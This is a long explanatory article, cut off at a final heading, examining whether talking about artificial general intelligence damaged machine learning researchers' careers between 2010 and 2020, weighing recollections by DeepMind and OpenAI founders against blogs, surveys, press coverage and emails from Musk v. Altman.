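# Did talking about AGI damage careers? Machine learning researchers' accounts, 2010–2020

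## What did AGI mean in 2010, and why was it disreputable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. The largest AI companies now openly name it as their goal, but in 2010 very few people in mainstream machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, would have done so. Many researchers who were then working on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the dominant method in AI since about 2012) say that talking about AGI in the 2010s, or saying it would arrive soon, invited ridicule and put careers at risk. Some of them later founded the companies that now pursue it.

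Recollections of the period often confuse ridicule with damage to a career. A refused grant or a withdrawn job offer is harder for a scientist to live with than ridicule, and easier to check, since it tends to leave a written record. Judging the recollections takes some knowledge of what "AGI" meant at the time and why the term was disreputable.

### A new word for an old goal

"Human-level AI" is an older phrase that meant roughly the same thing as "AGI" but sounded more respectable. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had spent fifty years in the field, preferred it. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he described the goal as building artifacts that could do most of the things people do that seem to take intelligence.

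Two people could agree that human-level AI was thirty years off and have quite different machines in mind, because there were several tests for it. The best known was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. In a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes this proposal alongside a more modest test of tool use, in which a machine must walk into a randomly chosen home and make coffee. To show students how much the employment test demanded, Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, picked jobs from a list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper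 and marriage counselor.

A forecast of when such a machine will arrive is called a "timeline". In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. Nilsson, who reports the bet, was sure that human-level AI would come, but said only that it would probably be "sometime in this century".

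The term AGI spread through a book. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a collection of papers on machines with general intelligence and wanted a title for it. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for one of Goertzel's companies and who in 2010 would co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out under that name in 2007. (Mark Gubrud had used the phrase a decade earlier, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it did not catch on.)

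Using the term "artificial general intelligence" implied a criticism of most colleagues' work. Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute explained on its website, in a passage Nilsson quotes, that "general" marked a contrast with "the bulk of mainstream Artificial Intelligence (AI) work", which dealt with specialized abilities.

A yearly AGI conference followed, beginning in Memphis in March 2008, with its own organizers and proceedings. Machine learning researchers built their reputations elsewhere, mainly at the two large conferences now known as NeurIPS and ICML. The AGI conference never merged into either, but it was still running in 2020, when the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) opened with an invitation to that week's free online meeting.

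AGI was also associated with people and ideas that many academics found embarrassing. Goertzel was director of research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit named after the "singularity", a hypothetical moment when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. Nilsson introduces AGI directly after Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, and says that some of Kurzweil's predictions "seem rather outlandish" and that the whole idea "has provoked much derision". A professor who used the term "AGI" in 2010 risked being associated with that group, whatever he or she meant by it.

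### Promises and winters

Human-level AI was the stated aim of the field's founders, as Nilsson shows at length, and they gave no sign of being ashamed of it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said in a talk that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

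AGI was disreputable because AI research had lost funding after earlier promises failed. Historians usually count two of these "AI winters", periods in which funding and interest collapsed. The first came in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, lost patience. The second came in the late 1980s, and many senior researchers of 2010 had lived through it.

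That later winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) blamed the boom partly on the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems", whose "flamboyant quality" had helped to feed unrealistic expectations. At a 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale had already described a "deep unease among AI researchers" who had been around for more than about four years. He proposed "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

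Neither worked in time. Between 1987 and 1989, DARPA's budget for basic AI and its related Strategic Computing program fell from $47 million to $31 million, according to figures Nilsson takes from the historian Alex Roland. AI companies closed, some of the larger computer manufacturers shut down their AI research, and the field's American association shrank to between 4,000 and 5,000 members by 1996. But over the same two years, DARPA increased its funding for Carnegie Mellon University's work on speech understanding and self-driving vehicles, projects with a definite task and a visible result.

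A one-third cut to an agency's budget also hurts people who never promised anything. Every researcher therefore had some reason to care what colleagues said in public, and McDermott's call for discipline suggests that at least some did. This risk to their own funding largely explains why later talk of AGI could annoy researchers who had no part in it.

At the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being taken for wild-eyed dreamers, Markoff (2005) reported in the New York Times. His article, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*, covered a desert race for robot cars in which a Stanford vehicle had just driven 132 miles of Nevada in under seven hours. It presented this as a triumph for a field with a long record of disappointment. By 2005 this avoidance was already in the past.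 The term "AI" was recovering, and suspicion seems to have shifted to the more ambitious version of the idea.

### The retreat to measurable problems

During the second AI winter, Nilsson writes, "one heard fewer brave predictions". Researchers turned from "strong" AI, which aims to mechanize human-level intelligence, to "weak" AI, which builds programs that help people with particular tasks. They became content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, search tools and word processors.

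Standards of evidence changed along with the goals. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, complained that AI researchers rarely published proper evaluations, and proposed criteria for each of five stages of a project. Eight years later Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996), in *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, asked a panel for concrete problems that were still ambitious "yet not so open-ended". Nilsson, one of the panelists, proposed a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building. It had to do or learn any task the occupants might reasonably expect, given its body and sensors, and work for a year without returning to the factory. That is close to human-level AI for one building, but framing it as an engineering specification made it suitable for a panel at the field's main American conference.

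Nilsson spent some fifteen years trying to coax colleagues back to the larger aim. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described how the field had begun by seeking the general problem-solving ability of humans and had shifted to "performance programs" with narrow expertise. He was hopeful: AI stood at the start of another transition, in which general programs would use the specialized ones as tools, much as people do. The 2005 essay pressed the case again, and its title reads both as a scoff and as an instruction. By April 2008 Nilsson's lecture slides listed the many fields that were using AI's tools, from genomics to aeronautics, and then stated flatly: "But Little Work is Being Done Toward HLAI. Why?" (HLAI is short for human-level AI.)

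In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Nilsson as saying that concern for "respectability" had had a "stultifying effect on some AI researchers". Nilsson had heard them say that critics used to mock AI for its "flossiness", but that the field had since made solid progress, so "let us not risk losing our respectability". Bostrom adds that other founders of the field, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, shared Nilsson's view.

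The worry had a basis, because some eminent computer scientists did look down on AI. When Nilsson asked Edsger Dijkstra for his opinion, Dijkstra replied in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson* that automatic theorem proving was "a respectable branch of AI" and that this was about the best he could say of the field. AI also went through a "long drought" of Turing awards, computing's highest prize, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. The drought ended only in 2011, when the award went to Judea Pearl, who had rebuilt much of the field on probability and statistics.

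Still, respectability is only one possible answer to Nilsson's question. Another, which can be inferred from the 2008 slides, is that the specialized tools worked and researchers in other sciences wanted them. A researcher could also have avoided general intelligence because nobody knew how to make progress on it. Others rejected the goal on its merits. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, whom Nilsson cites as opponents, argued that aircraft fly without imitating birds and that "human cognition is not in short supply". Scientists routinely argue that each other's goals are mistaken, and it would be wrong to count every such argument as stigma.

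Neural networks also had low standing before 2012, when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Many reviewers and hiring committees had preferred other methods. A deep learning researcher who remembers being rejected in those years may have been rejected for working on neural networks rather than for talking about AGI.

### Four kinds of talk, four places for harm

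"Talking about AGI" covers at least four acts: using the word, naming AGI as a personal or company goal, giving a near date for it, and warning that it would be dangerous. Such warnings could extend to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. A listener might object to one of these acts but not the others. Nilsson's history, written just as the decade began, contains examples of all four, along with his reactions as a senior insider.

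| Kind of talk | Example | Nilsson's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Using the word | Goertzel's research institute | Treats "AGI" as a near-synonym of "human-level AI" |
| Naming the goal | The founders; Nilsson's own essays | Endorses it and expects it to remain AI's long-term goal |
| Giving a date | Kurzweil's singularity in 2045 | Finds some of the predictions "rather outlandish" and offers only "this century" |
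| Warning of danger | Stephen Omohundro, on machines with drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources | Grants "valid concerns", but doubts that people can agree on the values to build in |

Nilsson was sympathetic to the idea of AGI and at the end of a distinguished career, so his mildness is weak evidence of how a hiring committee would have treated a new PhD. Still, it is suggestive that even he avoided endorsing predicted dates for it.

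It also mattered who was talking about AGI. In March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported the founding of a company that would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. The man behind it, Jeff Hawkins, did not need a grant committee's approval. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, who thought the whole enterprise misguided, attributed the wide coverage to Hawkins, whom the PalmPilot had made "both wealthy and respected".

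Talking about AGI could hurt a researcher's chances of getting grants, academic or industrial posts, publication, or investment in a company. A refusal of any of these is a *material penalty* if someone can trace it to talk of AGI. Funders turn down most proposals, good conferences reject most papers, and investors pass on most start-ups, so a refusal proves little until a referee's report, a letter or a witness to the decision connects it with AGI. Mockery, eye-rolling, avoidance and private disparagement, without a recorded loss of this kind, are *social disapproval*. Disapproval can still do damage by persuading people to keep quiet, but researchers who kept quiet never found out what would have happened if they had spoken.

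Some testimony about the period describes what happened to the speaker, but much of it describes what the speaker believes others feared or suffered. Nilsson's remark on respectability falls somewhere between, since he had heard the colleagues himself but names nobody who lost anything. Such remarks become stronger when people repeat them. Santilli, who copies Bostrom's passage onto a personal website, introduces it by claiming that researchers this century have been "very afraid" even to try for AGI because others might think them cranks. Nilsson had spoken only of "some AI researchers" and a wish to stay respectable.

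The date of an account also matters. An email or interview from 2012 shows what someone was willing to say in 2012, while a recollection from 2023 comes after a decade in which the speaker's side won. The people who speak are also not typical of all those affected. Founders of famous laboratories give interviews, but students who dropped the subject or left the field seldom do. This selection effect could understate the damage, because the people hurt most may be silent, or overstate it, because successful people have a good story to tell about having been laughed at.

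## What do DeepMind's founders say happened to them?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and sold it to Google in 2014. Legg remembers people rolling their eyes and walking away in the early years, Suleyman remembers strange looks, and Hassabis remembers a field with almost nobody in it. None of these recollections includes a lost grant, job or publication, so the founders are describing social disapproval. Legg's account is unusually well supported because he described the same attitude on his blog before DeepMind existed.

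### Legg's account, 2020 to 2025

In 2020 Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". He said that even in 2010, when DeepMind was starting, its founders faced a lot of eye-rolling at conferences. By 2020 he thought the idea was gaining acceptance.

He gave a fuller version in February 2022 to the mathematician Hannah Fry, who hosts DeepMind's own podcast. In the excerpts published as *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he says that ten or twelve years earlier people "would literally just roll their eyes and just walk away". He says this happened to him several times, and that he has since met quite a few of these people, some of whom had applied for jobs at DeepMind.

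Legg mentions the eye-rolling and uses the phrase "lunatic fringe" in both accounts, but in 2020 he applied the phrase to the early 2000s and in 2022 to the years around 2010. He may have meant that the attitude lasted through both periods, but anyone using his testimony to date the stigma could be wrong by most of a decade. It is also a little unclear who walked away. The 2020 account mentions conferences, which suggests they were researchers, but the words "in the field" appear in the 2022 excerpts only because the transcriber added them.

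Legg returned to the podcast in December 2025 for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). This time he didn't recount any snub. Fry said in her introduction that Legg had been talking about AGI back when it was, "in his words, the lunatic fringe". Her remark repeats the earlier interviews and adds no new evidence.

Legg does not say in these interviews that anyone who rolled their eyes at him also refused him anything. He does not name the people or the conferences. He also gives no sign of whether they were strangers, whose reaction would matter very little, or people who later refereed his papers, whose reaction might have mattered a good deal. The one consequence he mentions is that former scoffers wanted to work for him. TIME reported that by 2023 he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it might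 be, to see how they reacted.

### What Legg wrote before he had a company

Legg's blog is better evidence than any of the interviews. At the end of 2009 he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and he used his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, to predict when AGI would arrive. His most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" was 2025, which he had been predicting for a decade. His average was 2028, since he gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin (2009) repeated the numbers on another blog before the end of the month, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

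One reader commented that members of an AGI mailing list were wasting their time in flame wars. Legg replied that the people on such lists were an unusual subset. He said most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and also left AGI out of their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank in academic circles where they work".

Legg had no laboratory to promote when he wrote that, and he was making a different point, about why mailing lists give a poor picture of the field, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. The remark also describes something more serious than disdain, because researchers who disguise the purpose of their work have changed how they behave. But Legg was reporting other people's fear. He did not say whether they expected to lose their jobs or only to face some unpleasantness if they were seen as cranks, or whether either had happened to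 anyone. "Most that I know" could be a handful of people. Elsewhere in the same thread he said he knew very few people who combined his interests, and he raised the problem of selection bias himself.

Legg did not follow his acquaintances' example. His doctoral thesis, which he defended in Lugano in June 2008, was titled "Machine Super Intelligence". The university's notice, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists five committee members. Marcus Hutter, his adviser, had devised the mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the thesis explored, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-adviser, was another enthusiast for general intelligence. Three other professors also had to judge the thesis. Legg got the doctorate, a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and then the job at the Gatsby Unit.

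He was just as open after joining the unit. He gave a talk there on the singularity, and by the end of 2009 someone had suggested that he and some of the unit's neuroscientists write a paper on what brain research could offer AGI designers. The Lecture List, a site listing public talks, advertised a lecture in which he would cover theories of machine intelligence and then ask whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

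On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg spoke for about two hours to some 50 people at Birkbeck College. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of his 43 slides, which presented a scenario for the early 2020s. Many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI, some with access to the largest supercomputers, and there would be no practical theory of how to make the result safe. Wood mentions many questions from the audience and no hostility. The hosts were UKH+, a transhumanist society, so the audience was unusually friendly to the subject.

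Legg, the most outspoken of DeepMind's founders, completed a doctorate and a postdoc at a leading institute with AGI on the cover of his thesis, and it did him no visible harm. This is evidence against a blanket penalty, but it is limited. Legg had picked an adviser who shared his goal, which most students could not do. A postdoc is also a temporary job. Seeking a permanent academic post would have been a harder test, but Legg co-founded a company instead.

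He kept talking about human-level AI after he had a company to protect. In 2011 he answered emailed questions about AI risk, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen, and guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Asked how much money the problem needed, he said it needed much more, but that the biggest issue was "cultural". He expected this to change as people came to believe that human-level AGI could arrive within their lifetimes. Until then, he wrote, "the serious study of AGI risks will remain fringe". He was describing only the study of risks, not AGI research in general. Still, he was using the word "fringe" nine years before the MIT Technology Review interview, which counts against the idea that he made up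 the memory once he was famous.

Some of the resistance Legg met was ordinary scientific disagreement. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had nothing to do with AGI. Under the 2009 post another reader, Carl Shulman, told him that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly with his dates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He was himself dismissive of cognitive science, which usually seemed to him "shaky and speculative", "almost like philosophy rather than science".

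### Hassabis on stage, Suleyman in company

The best-known image of the stigma is in journalist Hal Hodson's 2019 article on DeepMind and Google. It opens in August 2010, with Hassabis walking on stage in San Francisco. He starts to say that he will be talking about approaches to building AGI, but pauses before the word "AGI". Hodson presents him as a man who has just heard himself state an enormous ambition aloud.

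Hassabis's pause is weak evidence. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a yearly meeting run by the Singularity Institute, whose audience was among the least likely in the world to sneer at the term. He may have been nervous, or he may have become so used to avoiding the word among academics that he found it hard to say, and we can't tell which from the pause alone.

Hassabis's later statements are mostly about being alone. Between 2024 and 2026 he said several times that almost nobody was working on AI in 2010. In an interview about his 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he talked about carrying on when nobody believes you. Both remarks describe disbelief, not punishment. Most ambitious start-ups meet disbelief, in many cases with good reason.

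Suleyman's account is closer to Legg's. In a TED talk, Suleyman (2024) said that in 2010 even mentioning "AGI" would get you "some seriously strange looks and even a cold shoulder". People asked whether it was science fiction, and thought it was 50 or 100 years off, if it was possible at all. "People generally thought we were weird," he said, and conceded that in some ways they were. In *The Rise of Digital People*, recorded while he was running his next company, Inflection, he told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that most people who heard he worked on AI had taken him for "a weirdo futurist".

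Suleyman was not a researcher by training, and "most people" in the Bremmer interview seems to mean people in general. Being snubbed socially is little evidence of how grant committees behaved. However, the TED talk includes one observation about researchers, who would tell him that they were "only working on machine learning", because working on AI seemed "way too out there".

That fits what Legg wrote about AGI researchers who kept the term "AGI" out of their papers. It fits less well with Markoff's account, in which researchers had stopped avoiding "artificial intelligence" by 2005. Perhaps the habit lasted longer among the people Suleyman knew, or perhaps he has confused the two terms. Another possible explanation is that many of these researchers were working only on machine learning and were describing their jobs accurately.

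### Was nobody working on it?

Hassabis's claim about 2010 is false if taken literally, because AI was already an established academic field with large conferences, professors and government grants. Brooks (2018), a roboticist who had spent decades at MIT, thought that most researchers who entered AI in its first sixty years were drawn by the goal of human-level intelligence. If he is right, many researchers had this ambition but few admitted it.

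If "it" means AGI, the claim is closer to true but still false. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has summarized a survey of 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. Eleven were in academia, including four faculty members and six doctoral students, and two were researchers at major corporations. Seventeen of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. Another survey, at the 2011 conference, reached 60 people. AI Impacts (2018) reports that nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030, so Legg's dates would have surprised few people there.

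Goertzel took stock of a rival project, his own, in *What would it take to move rapidly* (October 2010). He and his colleagues had a 900-page design, a software framework called OpenCog, a team, and academic and industry researchers who were enthusiastic about giving advice, but they lacked proper funding. Stigma could explain the lack of funding, but so could funders' sincere doubts about the design.

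AGI was not a forbidden subject at mainstream conferences either. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence* that he co-organized a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in the mid-2000s. He describes AGI as "a controversial topic back then", and the deep learning researchers of the time as a very small group. Ng had no part in founding DeepMind and no reason to embellish its history.

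The claim that "nobody was working on it" is plausible only in a weaker form, that around 2010 very few people were pursuing AGI with modern machine learning, and fewer still had serious money. But Legg's blog comment complicates even this version. If most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the goal out of their papers, an outsider counting papers would have found almost no one. A stigma strong enough to silence people would make the field look emptier than it was, and Hassabis could be sincerely reporting how it looked. The emptiness doesn't prove there was a stigma, though, since researchers may simply not have known how to proceed.

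### Why founders tell the story

A history of ridicule helps a founder who later succeeded, because it makes the success look like foresight and today's critics look as mistaken as the earlier ones. In her 2025 interview with Legg, for example, Fry opens with the time when AGI was considered the lunatic fringe and closes by telling listeners that Legg has "had a habit of being right". In between, Legg confirms that he still gives even odds of AGI by 2028, and points to his 2009 blog as proof that he has been consistent.

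The consistency is mostly genuine, but the date and the definition of AGI have shifted somewhat. In the 2022 podcast he put the date for even odds at "somewhere around 2030-ish", and he now applies the 2028 date to what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would match the best that human minds have achieved, three to six years later. In 2009 he had written only of "roughly human level AGI".

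The story also helps with audiences who are not yet persuaded. Legg told Fry that he had urged the heads of Britain's leading universities to get every department thinking about AGI, and complained that specialists in other fields still treat AI as an amusing tool. Listeners who know that AI researchers once rolled their eyes at him can easily see those specialists as making the same mistake. Suleyman began a talk by recalling the cold shoulder he used to get, and went on to propose thinking of AI as "a new digital species". Hearing that earlier skeptics were wrong makes that proposal harder to dismiss.

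The founders have a motive to tell this story, but it has several things in its favor. They describe small slights such as eye-rolling, and someone inventing a history of persecution could have claimed worse. Suleyman also half agrees with the people who found him weird. The founders' agreement with each other is weaker evidence, since they worked together for years and must have swapped these stories many times. Legg's comment from the turn of 2010 is much stronger evidence. It also concerns academics who wanted to build AGI but said nothing about it in print, a group that DeepMind's founders never belonged to. Nobody has interviewed those academics about what they were afraid of.

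## What do OpenAI's founders say, and do the records of 2015 support them?

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman describes a harsher reaction to OpenAI than DeepMind's founders describe to their own company. He says a leading scientist at a large company's AI lab tried to turn reporters against OpenAI, partly because it talked about AGI. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the dispute made public many of the founders' private emails from 2015 onward, so Altman's account can be checked against what they wrote at the time. The emails contain much hostility between laboratories and a lot of worry about appearances, but nobody in them worries about being laughed at for wanting to build AGI.

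### Altman's eminent scientist

Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that OpenAI was "badly mocked" for a long time, and that when the founders announced it and said they would work on AGI, people thought they were "batshit insane", according to the transcript published as Auphonic's *Sam Altman*. He also recalled that an "eminent AI scientist at a large industrial AI lab" was privately messaging individual reporters. In his paraphrase, the scientist told them that OpenAI's people weren't very good, that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI, and that the reporters shouldn't give them the time of day.

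If this happened, it was more serious than the eye-rolling Legg describes, because the scientist was trying to deprive a new organization of press coverage. It still counts as social disapproval, since Altman doesn't mention OpenAI losing any coverage.

Altman doesn't name the scientist, the lab or any of the reporters, and no reporter seems to have confirmed receiving such a message. Because the messages went to other people, he must have learned of them indirectly, perhaps from a reporter who showed him one or from someone further removed. His statement that people thought the founders insane is a first-hand impression, but the story about the scientist is hearsay, told more than seven years later. A reporter who still has one of the messages could confirm it.

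Fridman did not press Altman and replied that OpenAI and DeepMind had been a small group "brave enough to talk about AGI" in the face of mockery. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Altman had the same reason as DeepMind's founders to enjoy the contrast between that mockery and his company's success.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, has said that AGI used to be "a dirty word". He was describing an attitude in the field and mentioned no rejection or loss of his own. A journalist who profiled him in October 2023 similarly called AGI "a prospect that few took seriously" when OpenAI began. The same profile, partly preserved as AIPressRoom's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, shows that Sutskever's career had suffered little by then. Google hired him after he helped build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and Dalton Caldwell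 of Y Combinator remembers Altman calling him one of the most respected researchers in the world. But his success is weak evidence about whether talking about AGI damaged careers, because he may not have said much about it while he was earning that reputation. His own view of AGI was also very different by the time he looked back. By 2023 he was treating it as a near-term inevitability, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Cofounder*.

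Other founders left evidence in emails they didn't expect the public to read. The most revealing is one that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, during a fight over who would control the company. They admitted that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean "because it seemed so hubristic". They also criticized AI experts for dismissing safety because those experts didn't really believe they would build AGI. So nearly two years after OpenAI's launch, two people working full time on AGI still found it slightly embarrassing to plan for, though neither mentioned ridicule.

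### What the founders announced

If Altman meant the launch statement, his memory is wrong on one point. Brockman and Sutskever wrote the statement, which OpenAI (2015) published on December 11, and they never used the term "AGI" in it. They used "human-level AI" twice, and came closest to defining it when they wrote that AI systems would keep losing their limitations and "in the extreme case" would match people on "virtually every intellectual task".

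Brockman and Sutskever described AGI without using the term, but they were careful about what they promised. They gave OpenAI's goal as advancing "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, and did not say that OpenAI would build a human-level machine. They called the date of such a machine "hard to predict", but said it would be important to have a leading research institution in place when one came within reach, and that they hoped OpenAI would grow into that institution. Their only comment on danger was that the damage human-level AI could do was as hard to imagine as the good.

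OpenAI seems to have revised the web page of its 2015 announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the statement the day it was published for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In that copy, the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's present page lacks the word "safely". Neither version contains "AGI", so the term was not removed later.

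Altman may have been thinking of something he said aloud, since the founders gave many interviews around the launch. He had also written openly about machine intelligence on his blog earlier in 2015. A researcher who read the statement would also have understood the founders' aim. "Said we were going to work on AGI" fairly summarizes what they intended, but it doesn't accurately describe their public wording.

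There is some reason to think the founders avoided the term "AGI" on purpose. In June 2015, Altman proposed to Musk a lab whose mission would be to "create the first general AI", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits (Field, 2026, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). In November, Musk wanted a clear focus on "the positive advent of strong AI". Later that month, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that the most important thing was for the message to appeal to the research community, or at least to the people OpenAI wanted to hire. If "AGI" was a disreputable term among researchers, "human-level AI" was the obvious substitute.

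The founders were willing to adjust their public message for researchers. In January 2016, Sutskever emailed the others that it would be fine to stop sharing their science as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it would help them recruit.

But Brockman also wrote in his November email that he didn't want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. Musk and Altman then traded versions of the opening paragraphs, and neither discussed what to call the goal. In February 2016 Sutskever was still writing "full human level AI" in a private email to Musk, with whom he had no need to avoid the term "AGI". The phrase in the launch statement may therefore have been the one Sutskever normally used. Brockman's email contained only a link to his draft, so it doesn't show whether the draft ever included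 "AGI".

Field's list of exhibits includes articles of incorporation for OpenAI, with a filing date of December 8, 2015, that give the company's purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This wording may come from a later amendment, since it is nearly identical to a mission statement that OpenAI published in 2018 and resembles nothing in the founders' emails of 2015. The exhibit is therefore not safe evidence of how they talked at the launch. If the wording does date from 2015, the founders put "artificial general intelligence" in a legal filing and then left it out of an announcement three days later.

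### How people reacted that month

Reporters treated the launch respectfully. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quoted the passage on human-level AI verbatim, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research* did the same with the line about matching people on every intellectual task. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) focused more on Musk, who had called AI possibly the "biggest existential threat to mankind".

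MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) is the most informative report, because its reporter had just spent a week in Montreal at NIPS (now NeurIPS). The reporter had noticed many AI researchers starting to think about the long-term implications of their work, and the conference had included a symposium on ethical issues ranging from unemployment to the survival of the human race. Most of the technical sessions, though, were about better algorithms and were "hardly the kind of thing to make you worry". The reporter thought deep learning would need much more before it reached even a toddler's intelligence, but called Sutskever a "wunderkind" and said it would be interesting to see how OpenAI developed.

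This expresses doubt about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but no contempt for the people attempting it. If an eminent scientist was messaging reporters that week, this article shows no sign of it. That is only weak evidence against Altman's story, because a reporter who received a private tirade could easily have ignored it and would have had no reason to print it.

No named researcher seems to have ridiculed the AGI goal in that month's coverage. OpenAI's launch statement lists five advisers, among them Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Yoshua Bengio, one of the leading figures in deep learning. Advising a well-funded lab poses little risk to a professor, and the announcement avoided the word "AGI". Still, the advisers had reputations to lose and evidently did not expect the association to hurt them.

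The sharpest criticism from those weeks came from people who thought OpenAI might succeed, and that its openness would then be dangerous. On December 17, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex questioned whether AI should be open. In Sutskever's summary, the post argued that if there is a "hard takeoff", in which a machine quickly becomes far more capable than people, and a safe machine is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps anyone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the post. This person had seen the founders praising open AI in interviews and warned that their approach was "actually very dangerous".

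Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook had its own AI lab, was ruder. He described Musk's fears about AI as "hysterical", in remarks that the New York Times asked Musk's office to respond to in April 2016. The head of a rival company was publicly scorning Musk, but for warning that AI could be dangerous. Zuckerberg also said that machines would never be "superhuman", so he apparently thought little of the more ambitious forecasts too.

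### What worried the founders in private

The founders thought a great deal about how OpenAI would look to outsiders. Musk wanted a name that didn't "sound too ominous", and he was wary of any association with the Turing test because it sounded "too much like we are replacing humans". He was anticipating public fear rather than ridicule from scientists. He also insisted on announcing a sum much larger than $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook.

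Similar worries recur in later emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". That September he objected to a deal in which OpenAI would have promoted Microsoft's products in return for cheap computing. In January 2018 he rejected a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency, saying it would cause a "massive loss of credibility".

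People this alert to embarrassment would probably have said so if they had thought the word "AGI" was a liability. The closest Musk came to saying so was in February 2016, when he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a true "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, and added, "That doesn't sound crazy to me." This suggests he knew it might sound crazy to others. Two months later, he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early supercomputer, and described the lab as a nonprofit with "the goal of developing safe AGI". Huang promised it one of the first units.

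These emails contain no complaints of mockery, but that is weaker evidence than it would be if the archive were complete. Lawyers for the two sides, and OpenAI in its own blog posts, chose messages about money, control and broken promises. An email complaining about a scientist's scorn would have helped neither side. The trial, which opened in April 2026, was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the exhibits Field describes contain nothing about mockery.

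In public, the founders were more guarded about dates than about the goal. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment could offer "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" if someone had the right algorithm. He said finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. By January 2018, Brockman was reporting that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. OpenAI's main public documents of the period contain no such forecast. The founders may have feared ridicule, or they may have been too cautious to publish a guess, particularly one that might spur competitors.

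### The Charter names AGI

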